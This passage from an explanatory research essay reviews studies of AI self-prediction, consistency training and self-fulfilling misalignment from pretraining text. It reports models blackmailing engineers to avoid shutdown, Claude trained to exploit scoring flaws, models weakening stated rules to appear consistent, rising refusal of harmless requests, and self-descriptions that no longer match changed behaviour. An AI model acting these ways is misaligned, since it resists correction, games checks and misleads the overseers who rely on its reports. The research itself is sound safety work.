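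An older result gives more support for self-knowledge. According to Binder and colleagues, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence in 2022 that a model is better at judging what it knows than a second model trained on the same data.

In the difficulty test by Ezra and colleagues, models with reasoning answered more exam questions correctly than models without it (88.2% against 80.1%), but were no better at ranking the questions by difficulty (68.3% against 68.7%). The scoring may partly explain why their self-knowledge seems not to have kept pace with their ability. If errors are independent, a model that gets 88.2% of questions right answers all four questions in a group correctly about 60% of the time. In those groups, the scoring orders the questions by difficulty using only the number of tokens the model used. For the strongest models, the test therefore mostly measures how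 well they predict the length of their answers, and much less how well they predict whether they will be correct.

### Forecasters trained from outside

If a model's forecasts about itself contain little that an outsider couldn't supply, a company might prefer to train the outsider. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, did this for two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. Their forecaster reads a record of one run, including the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. It then estimates one of two things:

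- the probability that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer;
- how much less likely the answer would become if someone removed a given part of the prompt.

The correct values for training came from running the target model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version. The forecaster started as a copy of the target model, with an added component that outputs a number instead of text. It was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when they were given the same records, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation.

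The forecaster did worse when Levy and colleagues removed the reasoning from the record, so the reasoning must contain information about future behaviour that the larger models missed when they read it as ordinary English. The forecaster also did worse when it started from randomised weights. This is weak evidence that a model's own learned abstractions help predict it, because starting from a copy of some other trained model might have worked just as well as starting from a copy of the target.

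Access to a model's internals doesn't automatically help an outsider predict its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a target model's internal states and asked it to predict the effects of prompt edits. Claude did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

An outside forecaster has its own weights, so the refund company could train it without changing how the refund model decides. But the company couldn't rely on that forecaster once tomorrow's run reads the forecasts, because Levy and colleagues' training data show what a model does when nobody has told it what it will do. The forecaster would also need examples of how the refund model reacts to forecasts.

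## When a model's forecasts change the model

The self-prediction tests described so far keep each forecast out of the run it predicts. In ordinary use, a forecast can affect later behaviour through several channels: an assistant's earlier answers stay in the conversation, developers train models on records of what models did, and much of what people write about AI ends up in the training text of later models. Some of these channels change the model's weights, so leaving the forecast out of a later prompt is not enough to keep it from influencing the behaviour it predicts.

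### Reading one's own earlier answer

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong (2026) measured how an earlier answer affects the next one in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong gave each model a yes-or-no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and wrote the answer into the model's own turn, as "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in another. Armstrong then asked a different question about the same thing, such as "Is chess physically demanding?", and compared the model's answers. The two conversations differ in a single token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

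On average, that one word changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points, except in the smallest Qwen3 model, where the change was 71 points. These averages probably understate the effect when a model's second answer is uncertain. In about two thirds of the tests of instruction-tuned models, the second answer already had a probability of at least 99%, and an influence that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.73 raises 0.99 only to 0.996.

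The second answer often moved away from the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in only 19% of the question pairs. Some of this is sensible, because calling chess a sport is a reason not to call it mainly a hobby. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer moved the second in the same direction in 12% of pairs under a system prompt to answer as a survey respondent, but in 81% under a system prompt to be a helpful assistant. The meaning of the questions can't explain this difference, because the pairs were the same. A company that estimates its refund model's reaction function under one system prompt therefore can't assume that even the direction of the effect will be the same under another.

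Armstrong lists the inserted first answers as a limitation, since an answer the model generated itself might affect it differently. For estimating f, insertion is an advantage, because f describes the effect of an intervention. A more important limitation is that the first answer isn't a forecast of the second. A forecast such as "I will approve this request" could well have a larger influence, because it bears on the decision far more directly than "chess is a sport" bears on whether chess is tiring.

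Most of the effect depends on a single direction in each model's internal state. Removing that direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect. In principle, a company that runs an open model could use this method to keep the model's own forecasts from changing its answers, though leaving the forecast out of the prompt is simpler. The removal also changed answers to questions asked without a forecast. Even with the gentlest version, two Qwen3 models gave the same answer as before to only 60% and 66% of those questions.

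A forecast can also appear within a single response, when a model reasons at length and writes down what it is going to do. Writing this down can change the action only if the choice is still open. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks which action an agent favours at successive points in its reasoning. The favoured action changed six times on average and typically settled around the middle of the reasoning. It settled before the agent first mentioned an action as a possible decision in only 37% of decisions, so in most cases that early mention could still influence the choice. Of the explicit answers that named a direction, however, 29 came before the choice had settled and 1,751 came after. Most of these answers therefore look like reports of a choice already made, although writing one down might still keep the agent from changing its mind again.

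### Training on a record of past behaviour

To improve a model's self-predictions, a developer can measure what the model does and train it to forecast those measurements. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They used yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behaviour, some worded so that "yes" affirms the behaviour and others so that "no" does. A model's acquiescence gap is how much more often it affirms a behaviour when "yes" is the affirming answer. They chose to have the models forecast this gap because it varies a lot between models, so general knowledge about AI helps little in predicting it.

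Each training example shows the model several questions of one kind and asks how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct completion is the model's own measured rate, for example 83. After training, Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts in 40 categories that the training had left out, and then measured the trained model's behaviour again. The middle columns give the correlation between forecast and measured gaps:

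| Model | Before training: own behaviour | After training: old behaviour | After training: new behaviour | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

All four models forecast their own behaviour better after training, but training also changed that behaviour, while the labels described the original models. After training, Qwen's forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with its original behaviour but only 0.85 with its current behaviour, so a developer who checked them only against the original measurements would overestimate their accuracy. Gemma and DeepSeek changed little, so their two correlations are nearly equal.

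Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed most, was partly describing the model it used to be. But its forecasts fit its new behaviour much better than the behaviour it had learned to forecast. Perhaps the training moved forecasts and behaviour together, since the same weights produce both. Even with a correlation of 0.93, Llama's forecasts could still have been consistently too high or too low.

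A model's forecasts can also improve because the model has become easier to predict. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after this training. But the average behaviour of other models, which involves no forecast, also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain may therefore come from Llama behaving more like other models. For Gemma the figures were 0.41 and 0.12, which leaves a larger gain specific to Gemma.

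Blandfort and Pawar write one round of this training as G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M)), where M₀ is the original model. Repeating it gives an iteration:

1. Measure the behaviour of the current model, M, which at first is M₀.
2. Train a fresh copy of M₀ to forecast those measurements.
3. Make the result the new M and return to step 1.

The process settles when G(M) = M. Training on M's record then produces a model that behaves the same way, so the labels are true of the model that learned them. The labels are accurate once the measured behaviour stops changing, even if the weights still differ a little.

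Blandfort and Pawar ran a single round, which can't show whether the process would settle. Suppose that the refund model approves 40% of some type of request, and that after one round of training it approves 30%. At least three different rules for how the labels affect behaviour would produce this change:

| Approval rate after training on a recorded rate b | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Outcome |
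|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, whatever b is | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% | settles at 30% |
| 10% plus half of b | 40% | 30% | 25% | 22.5% | approaches 20% |
| 70% minus b | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% | never settles |

As with repeated forecasts, the rates converge from any starting point if a change in the labels always changes the resulting behaviour by at most a fixed fraction (less than 1) of that change. A second round of training and measurement would be enough to distinguish these three cases.

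The developer can also avoid the iteration by using the trained copy only to forecast M₀. The relevant correlations are then those with the old behaviour, which range from 0.71 to 0.95.

### Rewarding agreement between words and deeds

Instead of training on a fixed record, a developer can reward a model whenever its description of itself agrees with what it does. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, ask the model in one conversation how it handles some type of request and give it an actual request of that type in another. Call the explanation e and the behaviour b. A score φ(e, b) is high if the explanation predicts the behaviour, and training minimises

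L = −E[φ(e, b)],

where E is the average over explanations and behaviours that the model generates separately. The gradient has two parts:

∇L = −E[(∇ log p(b) + ∇ log p(e)) φ(e, b)].

The p(b) term makes behaviour more likely if it fits the explanation, and the p(e) term makes explanations more likely if they fit the behaviour. Pres and colleagues weight the behaviour term by λ and the explanation term by 1 − λ, so λ = 0 trains only the explanations and λ = 1 trains only the behaviour.

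A simplified case shows what the weighting does. Suppose that a model states that it rejects 90% of fraudulent claims but actually rejects 40%. Let training reduce the squared difference between the two rates, moving the actual rate with weight λ and the stated rate with weight 1 − λ. The quantity λ × stated rate + (1 − λ) × actual rate then never changes, because the two movements cancel in it. The rates therefore meet at 0.9λ + 0.4(1 − λ):

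| λ | Stated and actual rejection rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 90% |

Each of these results is a fixed point with perfect agreement, and they all get the same consistency score. Real training on generated text is less tidy, but the developer's choice of λ also influences which consistent model it produces.

Pres and colleagues first used the method on imaginary coins. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 of the coins they also trained it to state that probability, and for the other 50 they trained it only on flips. For 40 of the coins in this second group, they then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that fit its own flips, with λ = 0. The reward was the logarithmic score of the stated probability, averaged over the flips.

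They kept the last ten coins out of this stage to test whether the ability carried over. For these coins, R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than stating the average for every coin. A comparison model that learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten. Learning from its own behaviour thus worked about as well for the model as learning from correct labels, though the comparison is rough because it used only ten coins and one random seed.

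The second experiment was about refusals. The model described, for several kinds of sensitive request, what it would and wouldn't write. Eight judges, all the same language model prompted with different ethical outlooks, decided whether its responses followed these rules. To test the result, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as an outside auditor. It read each rule and wrote new requests that the model ought to refuse if the rule was accurate. A separate benchmark, HarmBench, counted how often the model gave in to harmful requests:

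| Training | Predicted refusals that came true | HarmBench failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15.0% |
| Explanations only (λ = 0) | 92% | a smaller reduction |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only (λ = 1) | 62% | 0.5% |

The best results in the two columns come from different models. Explanation training made the rules much more informative, and behaviour training made the model safer. The mixture did nearly as well on refusals and achieved most of the improvement in safety. However, behaviour training also made the model decline 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A comparison model that had learned only to give responses it endorsed, without any stated rule, did slightly better than the behaviour-only model on the auditor's test. The stated rules may therefore have contributed little to the rise from 36% to 62%.

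A model can also become more consistent by weakening its rule. In one example, a user asks the model to read university applications and highlight minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The untrained model's rule forbids promoting discrimination, but the model offers to help, and none of the eight judges finds the response consistent with the rule. After behaviour training, the model refuses. After explanation training, it still offers to help, but its rule now forbids only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. All eight judges approve both outcomes, even though they were told to reject any rule that isn't relevant to the request.

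A model that says it will refuse everything, and then does, would also be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues found that without precautions their models tended to adopt "be safe" as the rule for every kind of request, which is too vague to predict anything. So they added two standards that the consistency score lacks: they asked for concrete criteria and penalised refusals that the stated rule didn't require. The choice of training requests also matters. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with nearly all of them, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

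*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives a further reason not to treat consistency as a sign of quality. The study measured whether ten frontier models apply a concept the same way when they write an answer and when they later evaluate it. In a clinical test, the more consistent models were more prone to mistakes. A correlation across ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does suggest that developers need to check for each separately.

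Explanation training is still useful when it leads to a bad rule, provided that somebody reads the rule and then corrects the behaviour. The weakened rule about discrimination tells an auditor more accurately how the model behaves than the original did. Behaviour training needs no such correction, but its result can only be as good as the rule the model started with.

### Writing about AI that later models read

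Predictions about AI can also influence future models. If a model is trained on text predicting that AI systems will deceive people, it may learn to predict that an AI assistant will be deceptive, and then produce deception when it plays that role. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Alex Turner described the concern in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI* (2025), and in the discussion below it he called for experiments that scatter such text through the data used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

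An Anthropic experiment from the same year had used more concentrated training data. According to AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude constantly exploits flaws in the scoring of its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first version exploited such flaws more often, but most of the difference disappeared after any later training that addressed the model's behaviour.

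Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the kind of experiment Turner wanted. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and one from text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly or well. The models then chose between a harmful and an acceptable action in thousands of scenarios. This table gives the share of harmful choices:

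| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of harmful choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which is the best evidence here that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse. The evidence from added stories of bad behaviour is weaker. They raised the rate by 6 points in the scenarios that they covered and had no effect in the others. After the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the model that had read these stories made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. (Adding the stories only near the end of pretraining did produce a lasting increase.)

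Stories of good behaviour had a much larger and more lasting effect. After the same assistant training, and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on these stories chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But many of the stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, which is similar to the test. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, and the models were too small for more realistic tests.

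OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one version was trained on about 230,000 stories of AI behaving well, another on the same number of stories of AI behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on stories did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

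OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. The experiment added a limited amount of text at a late stage, so everything people have written about AI could still have a larger effect. The experiment also gives a reason not to assume that a model's answers to multiple-choice scenarios predict how it will act.

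AI Futures Project publishes scenarios in which AI goes badly wrong, so it has an interest in whether such stories affect the models trained on them. It argues that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does, and points out that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be rather than like a machine from a film. One more scenario would add almost nothing to the thousands of stories already in the training data. If the effect proved serious, companies could filter that data, which seems more practical than asking everyone to stop discussing the risks.

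Anthropic attributes at least one real failure to such text. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic believes that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil", and that its post-training at the time made the problem neither worse nor better. This is compatible with the view that post-training usually dominates, because a model may fall back on what it learned earlier in situations that post-training doesn't address. Tice and colleagues' work with a filtered model is the closest to a controlled test of Anthropic's explanation, but it didn't involve blackmail or a model of Claude's size.

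A small amount of post-training can reverse the effect of such documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with more than 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers of trading ships that follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. The model then learned the dispatcher's job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter and repeated the training, the rate fell to 13%.

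In conversation, the two versions were hard to tell apart. Both knew the charter, and both claimed about equally often to prefer rules to profit. The documents had given the model a description of how it would behave, and the model kept giving that description after a few examples had changed the behaviour. A company that asked each version to predict its own behaviour would probably have received nearly the same answer, which would have been wrong most of the time for one of them.
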